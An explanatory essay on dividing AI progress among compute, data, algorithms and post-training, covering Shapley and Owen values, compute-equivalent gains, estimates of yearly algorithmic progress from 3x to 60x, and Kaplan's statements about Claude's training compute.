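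accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C rises with the log of compute, and D rises with the log of the number of images. Both also rise with the year, which stands in for better algorithms. Suppose ten years pass and compute grows 10,000-fold, while D stays at AlexNet's level. Under the published coefficients, accuracy rises from 60.7 percent to 77.9 percent with the extra compute alone, to 79.0 percent with the better algorithms alone, and to 83.9 percent with both.

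Compute therefore gets 74 percent of the gain if it comes first and 21 percent if it comes last. Its Shapley value is the midpoint, 48 percent. So a statement that compute and algorithms contributed about equally can be an average of two very different answers. The range is wide because, in the equation, the effects of compute and algorithms overlap heavily as accuracy approaches its ceiling, and their separate gains add up to about 12 points more than the joint gain. That overlap may well be real, but it is inferred from the equation rather than measured by training the missing models.

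### Dividing progress in language models

Two years later Ho and colleagues did the same for language models, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains to scaling up models and datasets, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

Those ranges look like margins of error, but they are mostly differences between pairs of models. The highest figure for algorithms, 41 percent, comes from comparing a 2012 recurrent network (the older family of designs that includes the LSTM) with a 2016 LSTM. The lowest, 5 percent, comes from comparing a 2018 Transformer with GPT-2. The share also depends on the reference model when the newer model stays the same:

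| Reference model for GPT-3 | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | 93% | 7% |

These are three different gains, so the shares can differ. "Algorithms' share of GPT-3's performance" is therefore undefined until someone names the older model used for comparison.

Most of what the study counts as algorithmic progress is greater efficiency in using data. Between the 2012 network and GPT-3, data efficiency accounts for 16.8 percent of the gain and parameter efficiency for only 2.1 percent. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between a model that learns more from the same text and one that trained on better text. Much of the 19 percent credited to algorithms could therefore be due to better data. The study also leaves out post-training, so its shares don't cover reinforcement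 learning.

The shares divide the reduction in perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A fall in loss from 5 to 4 lowers perplexity by about 94, while a fall from 3 to 2 lowers it by about 13. Measuring the same improvement in loss could therefore give quite different shares.

### How the equation decides the interaction

In simplified form, the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted is

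loss = A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The factors g and h are the yearly gains in efficiency, and they are the same for models of every size. The equation also adds the parameter term to the data term, so model size and data cannot interact when gains are measured in loss.

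Ho and colleagues calculated from the fitted rates that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues cite this figure for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues put the growth in physical compute at roughly a million-fold. In log terms, algorithms would account for about 42 percent of the combined growth, which is above the top of the range from the Shapley calculation. The 42 percent is a share of the growth in effective compute, whereas the Shapley calculation divides a fall in perplexity.

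The 22,000x figure depends on the assumption that progress is independent of scale. The researchers urge caution, noting that their data contain no gain of even 10,000x and that some innovations may help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues later found that kind of gain in the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. The estimate is also very uncertain even if the assumption holds. In the preferred model, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the two ends of that interval imply reductions in compute of about 100 million times and about 300 times.

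A made-up example shows how the assumption affects the Shapley values. Suppose the part of the loss that comes from limited model size is 1.0 for a small model with old methods, 0.5 for a large model with old methods, and 0.25 for a large model with new methods. Nobody has trained a small model with new methods. If progress is independent of scale, its figure would be 0.5, because the new methods halve the large model's figure. If the new methods work only at large scale, it would be 1.0.

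In the first case, scale and algorithms each get half of the 0.75 reduction. In the second, scale gets 0.625 and algorithms 0.125, so algorithms' share falls from 50 to 17 percent. Both cases fit the three existing models perfectly. Averaging over orders treats real and imagined models the same way, so the resulting shares don't show that one of the numbers was assumed.

### Filling in the missing models

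Instead of using an equation, an analyst could fill the gaps with the average score of the existing models that share a feature. This avoids inventing models, but it can give credit to features that do nothing. Suppose every large model in a survey scores 80, every small one scores 10, and only the large ones use a new file format, which has no effect on scores. Large models and models with the new format both average 80, so scale and the file format each get 35 of the 70 points.

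Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) ran into this problem with a real dataset in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They were using Shapley values for a related purpose, dividing a single prediction among a model's inputs. They trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten patient measurements, and it ignored seven of them. When they filled in missing measurements with averages over similar patients, the ignored measurements still received credit, so Shapley's four conditions held for the averages but no longer for the model.

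Their broader point applies directly to AI progress. Once every combination has a score, Shapley's theorem gives only one way to divide the gain, but it does not determine how to assign those scores. Different scoring methods give very different shares, which in their view makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as an argument for any particular set of shares.

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22, because averages credit a cause for the effects of other causes that tend to accompany it, while formulas for unseen combinations require extrapolation. Training the missing models would avoid both problems but would take more computation. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the languages in a model's training text as players and the fall in test loss as the payoff. Exact values for K languages require 2ᴷ − 1 trained models, or 1,023 for ten languages. They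 instead used an approximation that needs only one training run, and made their estimates on small models.

Their results give some hope that small experiments can stand in for large ones. Across six languages, the estimated contributions of each language to the others were nearly the same for a model with 50 million parameters and one with 243 million (a correlation of 0.989). But both models are small, and the contributions of languages may be unusually stable across model sizes. Japanese text helps a model with Chinese partly because the languages share vocabulary, whatever the model's size. The value of post-training, by contrast, can change sharply as the base model improves.

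Even with Shapley values, someone has to define what it means for a cause to be absent. Cao and colleagues keep the total amount of text fixed, so a model without Japanese has more text in the other languages. If they had deleted the Japanese text without replacing it, each language would have received some credit for adding to the quantity of data.

Mertens and colleagues could divide the gain between two models without averaging over the orders in which factors are added, because their equation is additive in log-odds. They needed Shapley values only to divide the variation among all their models. Across those models, compute, developer and release date are correlated, so the credit for the variation they jointly explain depends on which enters the regression first.

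### Splitting and merging causes

Shapley values treat each item on the list of causes as one player, but there is rarely one correct list. In the invented example, post-training might really be two stages, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nothing about the models changes if the developer lists the stages separately, but the shares do:

| How the developer lists the causes | Scale | Data | Post-training |
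|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | 37.2 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Post-training as two stages that work only together | 33.3 | 14.6 | 22.2 |
| Post-training as two methods, either of which is enough | 41.1 | 17.8 | 11.2 |
| Data and post-training as one cause | 39.0 | 31.0 for both | |

In the second row, post-training is split into fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its 18-point interaction with scale now involves three players. Each gets 6 points, which gives the two parts of post-training a total of 12, up from 9 when it was a single player. Splitting a cause into parts that need one another therefore tends to raise its total share of an interaction.

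The third row has the opposite result. If two methods do the same job, whichever comes second in an order adds nothing, so each lowers the other's share. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example, in which adding an exact copy of one input changes every input's share even though the predictions stay the same. Changing only the bookkeeping moves post-training's total share in the invented example from 16.7 points to 22.2 or 11.2.

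This matters most when some causes are listed in finer detail than others. If an engineer lists "more compute" as one item and data improvements as twelve, that choice affects the shares, and the direction of the effect depends on whether the improvements need or duplicate one another.

This probably affects the published studies less. Erdil and Besiroglu also split algorithmic progress into better use of compute and better use of data. For all 11 pairs of models, the two parts add up to the original share for algorithms. Shapley values do not always add up this way, so the researchers most likely ran the calculation with the parts separate and then added them. If the ten-year case above includes the slower gain in data efficiency, merging the two parts changes algorithms' share by only about 0.2 percentage points.

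### Dividing the gain one release at a time

The choice of reference model affects each cause's share as well as the size of the gain. Suppose the developer in the invented example had released the scaled-up model, which scores 30, before adding better data and post-training. Scale alone accounts for the first 20 points. Of the next 50 points, from 30 to 80, data gets 22.5 and post-training gets 27.5. Dividing the gain from each release separately and adding the results gives scale 29 percent of the 70 points, while dividing the whole gain at once gives it 53 percent.

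Both calculations follow Shapley's rule exactly, and both add up to 70. But the first analyst uses only the order in which the releases came out, and so credits all of scale's interactions to the changes that came later.

Something similar appears to happen in the ImageNet results. Accuracy rises 27.6 points from AlexNet to ViT-e. The step from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e accounts for 10.0 of those points, which leaves 17.6 for the step from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101. When the published shares are applied to each step, algorithms account for about 56 percent of the total gain, compared with 42 percent when AlexNet and ViT-e are compared directly. The study lists 24.0 points for the first step, which is inconsistent with the other two figures, but using it would only raise the 56 percent to 59.

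Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the reference point to suit the purpose. For example, a comparison with an applicant of the same age is more useful to someone refused a loan than learning that their age counted against them. Similarly, a developer with no prospect of more compute could use an equally large older model as the reference. Scale then gets no share of the gain, and the 22.5 and 27.5 points are the shares of the two things the developer can still change. This is a sensible use of Shapley values for that developer, but it doesn't establish what caused the progress in general.

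### Combinations that make no sense

In game theory, any group of players could in principle form. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that in other applications some combinations should not count, and that including them is one reason Shapley values can mislead.

For example, a base model that never succeeds learns nothing from reinforcement learning. Suppose a weak base scores 0 with or without reinforcement learning, while a strong base scores 30 without it and 60 with it. The Shapley value of reinforcement learning is the average of its gains on the two bases, 0 and 30, which is 15 points. The stronger base gets the remaining 45.

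The zero is a real result, since reinforcement learning does achieve nothing on that base, but it may not belong in the average. No developer would knowingly pay for that run, and a method's failure where it cannot work hardly seems relevant to how much it contributed where it did. If we exclude that order, only one remains, and each cause gets 30 points, which doubles the share of reinforcement learning from 25 to 50 percent.

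Fitted equations can make this worse because they usually return a score even for a combination that could not work. An equation fitted to successful post-trained models might well predict a sizeable gain for the hopeless base model. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers exploited the same weakness. The researchers built discriminatory models that behaved differently on unrealistic inputs. An explanation tool based on Shapley values relied on such inputs, so it made the models look fair.

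*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes a repair. As Kumar and colleagues explain it, the method averages only over orders that fit what we know about the causes, such as those that place a cause before its effects. If scale must come before post-training in the invented example, three of the six orders remain. Scale's share falls from 37.2 to 23 points, data's rises slightly to 17, and post-training's rises from 16.7 to 30.

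However, the method gives up symmetry, so it no longer splits the interaction equally. It assigns the whole interaction to whichever factor comes later. That is defensible when the excluded combination is impossible, but when it is merely unusual, the restriction makes the judgment of what mattered depend on the order in which developers happen to work.

### Grouping the causes first

Guillermo Owen gave a better answer to the splitting problem in 1977, when he extended Shapley's rule to players who belong to groups. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes his method in two steps. The groups first divide the total among themselves by Shapley's rule, and each group then divides its part among its members. The equal-split version divides the value of each interaction equally among the groups that take part in it, then divides each group's part equally among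 its members who are involved.

When fine-tuning and reinforcement learning form one group, post-training gets 16.7 points no matter how many stages the developer lists. If the two stages work only together, each gets 8.3 points. Likewise, an engineer can list twelve data improvements without changing scale's share, as long as all twelve belong to the same group.

But someone still has to choose the groups:

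| Groups | Scale | Data | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cause by itself | 37.2 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Scale and data together | 36.3 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| Data and post-training together | 39.0 | 15.3 | 15.8 |

The second row groups the causes into pretraining and post-training, and the third into compute and everything else, which are both common ways to frame the debate. The shares differ much less than they did under splitting, so Owen values are an improvement, particularly when the groups follow from a clear question. They work less well for causes that belong in two groups at once, such as mid-training or synthetic data.

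### Reporting the interactions separately

The other main fix is to report interactions separately instead of dividing them among the individual causes. For the eight models, a developer could report the three separate gains and the four interactions, and readers would see that more than half of the gain came from combinations.

Reporting every interaction becomes impractical with many causes. Ten causes have 45 pairs and 1,013 interactions in all, so researchers usually want to report only the separate effects and the pairs. They must then divide the gain from larger interactions among the terms they report. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, show that the natural extensions of Shapley's four conditions no longer determine a single way to do this. The table compares two methods that meet all of these conditions, and its first column shows every interaction in full.

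| | All interactions shown | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 20 | 20 | 18.2 |
| Data | 6 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Post-training | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Scale and data | 9 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Scale and post-training | 18 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| Data and post-training | 4 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| All three | 11 | | |

The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the separate effects unchanged and divides the 11 points among the pairs. Faith-Shap fits the separate and pair effects as closely as possible to the scores of all the combinations, while matching the old and new models exactly. This reduces post-training's separate effect to almost nothing. A third method, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single causes and adds pair effects. The single values already add up to the full gain of 70, so including the pair effects in the sum would overstate it.

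Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap because it fits the scores most closely. That is a good reason to use it when approximating a large table with a few numbers. With three causes there is no need to approximate, and the first column is clearer. Even the seven numbers in that column depend on the starting point. Scale and post-training interact by 18 points on the old data and by 29 on the new, so a developer who worked backwards from the new model would report different interactions for the same eight scores.

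## Expressing every cause as an amount of compute

Shapley values divide a gain measured in points or in loss. The other common method expresses each cause as the amount of training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a developer uses 100 times more compute, along with better data and a better architecture that each have the same effect as multiplying compute by 10. Its effective compute has grown 10,000-fold. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 factors of ten, so scale gets 50 percent of the gain, and data and architecture get 25 percent each. The order of the changes doesn't matter, as long as each factor stays the same at every scale and alongside every other improvement.

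Measuring gains in compute also removes the need to choose between percentage points and log-odds, because two models with equal percentage scores on a benchmark also have equal log-odds. If an old method needs ten times the compute to match a new model's score, the compute-equivalent gain is tenfold in either unit.

Even so, dividing one factor by another can mislead. Patel and Han report gains of 12.0x from data and 3.7x from recipes, and say that data contributed 3.24 times more, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. But if someone split the data gain into two equal steps, each would be worth about 3.5x, and recipes would seem to have contributed more than either step. Logarithms avoid this problem because the logs of the steps add up to the log of the whole data gain. On a log scale, data contributed 1.9 times as much as recipes, or 66 percent of the two separate gains combined. Those shares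 still assume that the gains are independent. As fractions of the log of the measured joint gain, which was about 15x, data's share is 92 percent and recipes' share is 48 percent, for a total of 140 percent.

### From image classifiers to reasoning models

Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet's performance, and found a 44-fold reduction. Researchers can test this directly because it only requires training new methods with small amounts of compute. It is harder to estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new model, since nobody has scaled the old method up that far and researchers usually have to extrapolate.

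Later work applied the same idea to improvements that do not reduce the compute needed for pretraining. In a 2023 study, Tom Davidson and colleagues made rough estimates that a single post-training technique usually improved performance as much as a 5x to 30x increase in training compute would. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of a roughly 10x increase on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

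These figures mean something different from the 44x. A developer today can match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. The 10x for reasoning is how much more pretraining compute would supposedly have raised the scores as much. That estimate can be useful even if nobody does the extra pretraining, but only if some amount of it would in fact have raised the scores that much.

### When no amount of compute is enough

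In an invented example, an old method scores 40 percent with 10²² FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute halves its distance from 60 percent. It scores 50 percent with 10²³ FLOP and 55 percent with 10²⁴. A new method trained with 10²² FLOP could then have any of these gains, depending on its score:

| Score of the new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10x |
| 55% | 100x |
| 57.5% | 1,000x |
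| 59% | about 21,000x |
| 60% or more | none exists |

The step from 55 to 57.5 percent is half as large as the step from 50 to 55, yet it multiplies the gain by the same factor of ten. At 60 percent, no amount of compute lets the old method match the new one, so the gain is undefined. Calling it infinite would give the new method a 100 percent share and every other cause zero, however much the other causes helped.

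This could easily happen with post-training. A base model that has never learned to stop and answer in the required format might fail a test no matter how large it is, even though a little fine-tuning would fix the problem. Researchers who fit a straight line to the old method's scores would still get a finite amount of compute, because a straight line never levels off.

The gain also varies greatly by benchmark. In the earlier example with two tests, scale added 2 to the log-odds on the knowledge test and 1 on the mathematics test, while post-training added 0 and 3. Suppose scale increased compute a hundredfold, and each further hundredfold increase would add the same amounts again. Post-training is then worth 1x on the knowledge test and 1,000,000x on the mathematics test. On an index that weights the two equally, it is worth 100x. A claim that reasoning training was "worth 10x" is therefore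 incomplete without the benchmark.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, causes the opposite problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT while using about 3 percent of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30x. The developers could not have used distillation to get the same gain at BERT's full budget, because they had no model trained with 30 times as much compute as BERT to learn from. Multiplying real compute by the gain from distillation therefore overstates what a developer at the frontier can do.

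### Two gains from one year of progress

Even when the gain is finite, it can depend on scale, as the LSTM and Transformer curves showed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which the dependence matters within a single year.

In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms. The scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms suggests that matching the new model with them would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a gain of about 3.3x from the better algorithms.

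The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, so the gain is 2.5x. The table gives the amount of compute that the 2025 algorithms would need to match each of the four combinations.

| | Trained with 10²⁵ FLOP | Trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 algorithms | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
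| 2026 algorithms | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

Economists face the same choice when they measure inflation. If people buy different things this year than last year, an economist can price last year's shopping basket in both years (a Laspeyres, or old-weight, index) or this year's basket in both years (a Paasche, or new-weight, index). The two usually give different rates of inflation, and both are correct. Here the training budget corresponds to the basket. The 2.5x is the old-weight figure, which measures how much the new algorithms would have added to last year's training run. The 3.3x is the new-weight figure, which measures how much more compute this year's model would have needed with last year's algorithms.

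The answer to Hernandez and Brown's question is different again. If the advantage of the 2026 algorithms changes steadily with log compute, those algorithms could match the 2025 model with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 2.1x reduction. This is the figure that matters to a competitor who wants to catch up with last year's model.

These differences can change which cause seems to matter most. Effective compute grew tenfold from the 2025 model to the 2026 model. In log terms, an algorithmic gain of 2.5x is 40 percent of that growth, and a gain of 3.3x is 52 percent. So algorithms contributed less than compute if the company evaluates them at the old scale, and more if it evaluates them at the new one. Averaging the two logs gives algorithms 46 percent, which is their Shapley value when the gain is measured in log compute. Economists average the same way when they calculate the Fisher index, which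 is the geometric mean of the two price indices. Here the geometric mean is about 2.9x, which is not the exact gain at either scale.

### Which figure an intelligence explosion depends on

Davidson had a particular question in mind. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI algorithms, and the improved systems would then make further improvements faster, all without more chips. Many models of this process depend on a number r, often estimated as

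r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest of these models, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Since training compute would stay roughly constant during such an explosion, the right numerator is the gain at a fixed budget, 2.5x. Using 3.3x instead makes the estimated growth rate about 31 percent too high, because growth rates are proportional to the logs of these gains. Correcting this would lower an estimate of r = 1.2 based on the larger figure to about 0.91, which is below the threshold.

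The correction can be much larger over a long period. In another of Davidson's invented cases, a new architecture is worth 1.1x when researchers discover it and 4x after training budgets have grown a thousandfold. An analyst who compares the methods from before and after the period would credit algorithms with 4x, though the gain would have been only 1.1x without the extra compute.

Davidson still expects the correction to be small for figures from AI companies, because they probably measure their progress every few months. Splitting the one-year example into quarters supports this. Suppose compute rises steadily through the year and each quarter brings an equal part of the improvement, with the same dependence on scale. If the company measures each quarter's gain against the previous quarter's algorithms and multiplies the four results, it gets about 2.7x using each quarter's new compute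 budget and 2.6x using the old one. The same calculations over the whole year gave 3.3x and 2.5x.

Frequent measurement leaves out some of the growth, though. Combined with the threefold increase in compute, a gain of 2.7x makes effective compute grow about eightfold, not tenfold. The difference comes from old improvements that became more valuable as the company scaled up, which the quarterly method doesn't attribute to any cause. Davidson is also only guessing at how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the figures for both calculations.

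### Why yearly estimates run from 3x to 60x

Researchers often report algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. The best-known estimates are far apart:

| What the estimate compares | Yearly gain | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Scores on a capability index, best models at each date | about 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
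| All training, one researcher's judgment | about 10x | 2x to 50x |

The lower two ranges are 80 percent intervals and the upper two come from 95 percent intervals, so their widths are not strictly comparable. But the central figures also differ greatly. Over two years, 3x a year compounds to 9x and 60x a year to 3,600x.

The 3x figure is equivalent to the halving time of about eight months from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which leaves out post-training. The table's range is wider than the original paper's because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data.

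The 6x comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues used capability scores that include some gains from post-training. They estimated how much compute raises the score by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama families, since models in one family share a training recipe. On average, a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by about 0.39. Among the best models at each date, the part of the score that compute did not explain rose by about 0.30 a year. Matching that yearly rise with compute alone would take 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6, times as much compute each year.

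That calculation is very sensitive to how much scores rise with added compute. It gives algorithmic progress of about 4x a year using the Llama 2 family, where scores rose relatively quickly with compute, and about 20x using the Llama 3.1 family, where they rose more slowly. The less added compute raises scores, the more compute an improvement appears to be worth, as in the example of the method that levels off at 60 percent. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different, and the estimate depends on only three families of four models each.

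The estimate also depends on which models are followed. The best models at each date are not always the most efficient, because a company can build a better model by spending more. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best scores for their compute, the estimate rose from 6x to about 9x a year. These figures all assume that the gain is the same at every scale. The researchers acknowledge that it might be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they did not have enough data to test this.

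### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimate, 16x to 60x a year, comes from an analysis published in December 2025. The analyst took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, the analyst found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a line to the decline in compute. Compute fell by 16x a year on the median line and by 57x a year on a weighted average of the lines.

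This measures catching up, which could well be faster than progress at the frontier. The first company to reach a level of capability has to discover how, while later ones know that it is possible and may know the method. They can also train on the outputs of models that have already reached that level, and the compute used for those models is usually not counted.

A critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models look like a large advance when compared with an inefficient one. The analyst repeated the calculation without either model. The average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the critic withdrew that claim.

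The variation between the lines, from about 2x a year to about 30,000x, is a bigger problem. The steepest line covers less than seven months, so the calculation extrapolates a short-lived drop in compute to a full year. Leaving out that line and keeping the other published weights lowers the average from 57x to about 25x, while the median again stays near 16x. In an even more extreme case described by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

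Newer models may also score higher partly because they were trained for the benchmarks or saw leaked test questions. Training FLOP doesn't include the compute that reasoning models use to answer questions. The analysis also excludes several proprietary models because their training compute is unknown. If one of them reached a score early with little compute, then the compute first needed for that score was lower than the analysis assumes, and progress was slower than it looks.

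The median is therefore more believable than the average, and even the median probably overstates progress in methods alone. The analyst's overall estimate for the following year was 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x, which includes the 3x and 6x estimates.

### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

More data would reduce the noise in these estimates but would not remove a problem that Parker Whitfill raised in 2025. As Epoch AI explains, the equation behind the 3x estimate assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. But some labs have better methods than others, and a lab's methods may affect how much compute it chooses to use, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

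An invented example shows how the bias can work in either direction. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and better methods add 5 points a year at every lab. The true rate of progress is then 10^(5/10), or about 3.2x a year. Suppose also that one lab's methods are always 5 points better than another's.

If the better lab attracts more investment and uses ten times as much compute as the other, its models score 15 points higher. An analyst who assumes that both labs have the same methods will conclude that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. The yearly gain of 5 points then looks equivalent to multiplying compute by only 10^(5/15), or 2.2. If the better lab is instead short of chips and uses a tenth as much compute as the other, its models score 5 points lower. The analyst then concludes that a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, so the same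 yearly gain looks equivalent to multiplying compute by 10.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the Epoch AI article, reports that the true growth rate could be up to 9 times slower than the study found, and calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal." If "9 times slower" refers to growth on a log scale, 3x a year would become about 1.13x. This is the extreme case, not Whitfill's best estimate, but the growth estimate depends heavily on an assumption that is hard to test with the data.

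The *Rosetta Stone* study estimated the effect of compute by comparing models within the same family, which avoids much of the selection bias because those models share the same methods. When Ho and colleagues instead used every model with a compute estimate, their estimate of yearly progress among the best models fell from about 6x to 2.7x. They expected a lower figure because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this comparison attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Researchers must therefore choose between a few families with little selection bias and many models with more of it.

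### A personal range of 2x to 50x

After reviewing these estimates, Anson Ho settled on a best guess of 10x a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. Ho says this is a judgment that could change from day to day.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used older GPT models to estimate how MMLU scores rise with compute, and on that basis the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year. This is a direct comparison at similar compute, but it covers only one pair of models, and developers of newer models probably train for MMLU.

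The other comparison is between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10x a year, their methods would differ in efficiency by a factor of nearly a million. Ho doubts this because their designs are fairly similar, and suspects that better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the measured progress. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his doubt, as they found a total gain of only about 8x at small scale from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. An efficiency gain of "several times a year" is probably right for recent models, but the evidence doesn't justify a more precise figure.

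### Kaplan's statements about Claude

Almost all of these estimates rely on outside guesses of how much compute companies used. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that such guesses had typically been too high for Anthropic's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

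Kaplan's correction could raise estimates of algorithmic progress, by an amount that depends on how the errors vary over time. If outside estimates of compute are too high only for recent models, the yearly rates above are too low, because a new model that used a third of its estimated compute is three times as efficient as analysts thought. If the estimates are too high by the same factor for old and new models, the errors cancel and the rates don't change.

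The 10²⁶ figure is useful even without a share, because it shows that a company with good enough methods can advance the frontier with less compute than many people had assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) worries about what this means for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If dangerous models need less compute, smaller clusters would need monitoring too. That concern depends on how much compute a given capability requires today, not on algorithms' share of past progress.

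The figure includes post-training, according to a Twitter clarification that backslashN reports, but it still has limits. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" models could be under 10²⁶ FLOP while the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, are over it. And as with distillation, a total for one model's training would normally exclude the compute of any larger model that helped produce its data.

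Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low compute to rapid algorithmic progress. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from one year's low compute how much of the growth since an earlier year came from algorithms. As an invented example, suppose the best models used 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2022, 4 × 10²⁵ in 2024 and 8 × 10²⁵ in 2026, while methods improved by a steady 3x a year. The 2026 figure is consistent with Kaplan's limit.

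| Reference year | Growth in compute by 2026 | Gain from methods by 2026 | Methods' share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2x | 9x | 76% |
| 2022 | 200x | 81x | 45% |

Algorithms account for most of the growth since 2024 but not since 2022, although they improved at the same rate throughout. Their share rose because growth in compute slowed. If compute had not grown at all, their share would have been 100 percent, even if algorithms had improved by only a few percent. So saying that algorithms "dominated" may describe a slowdown in the growth of training compute as much as a surge in new ideas.

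The word "algorithmic" also needs a definition. If it covers everything except training compute, it includes better data, reinforcement learning, reasoning and the results of experiments, which need their own compute, as in Tadepalli's account of software progress. Kaplan likewise calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Compute can therefore be a minor part of the growth in training budgets and still be essential to the progress credited to algorithms.

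To turn the statement into a share, Anthropic would have to name an earlier model and a benchmark, publish the compute used for both models, and define which improvements count as algorithmic. It would also have to choose the scale at which to compare the old and new methods. In Davidson's example, all the other details are known, but algorithms account for either 40 or 52 percent of the gain, depending on the scale chosen.
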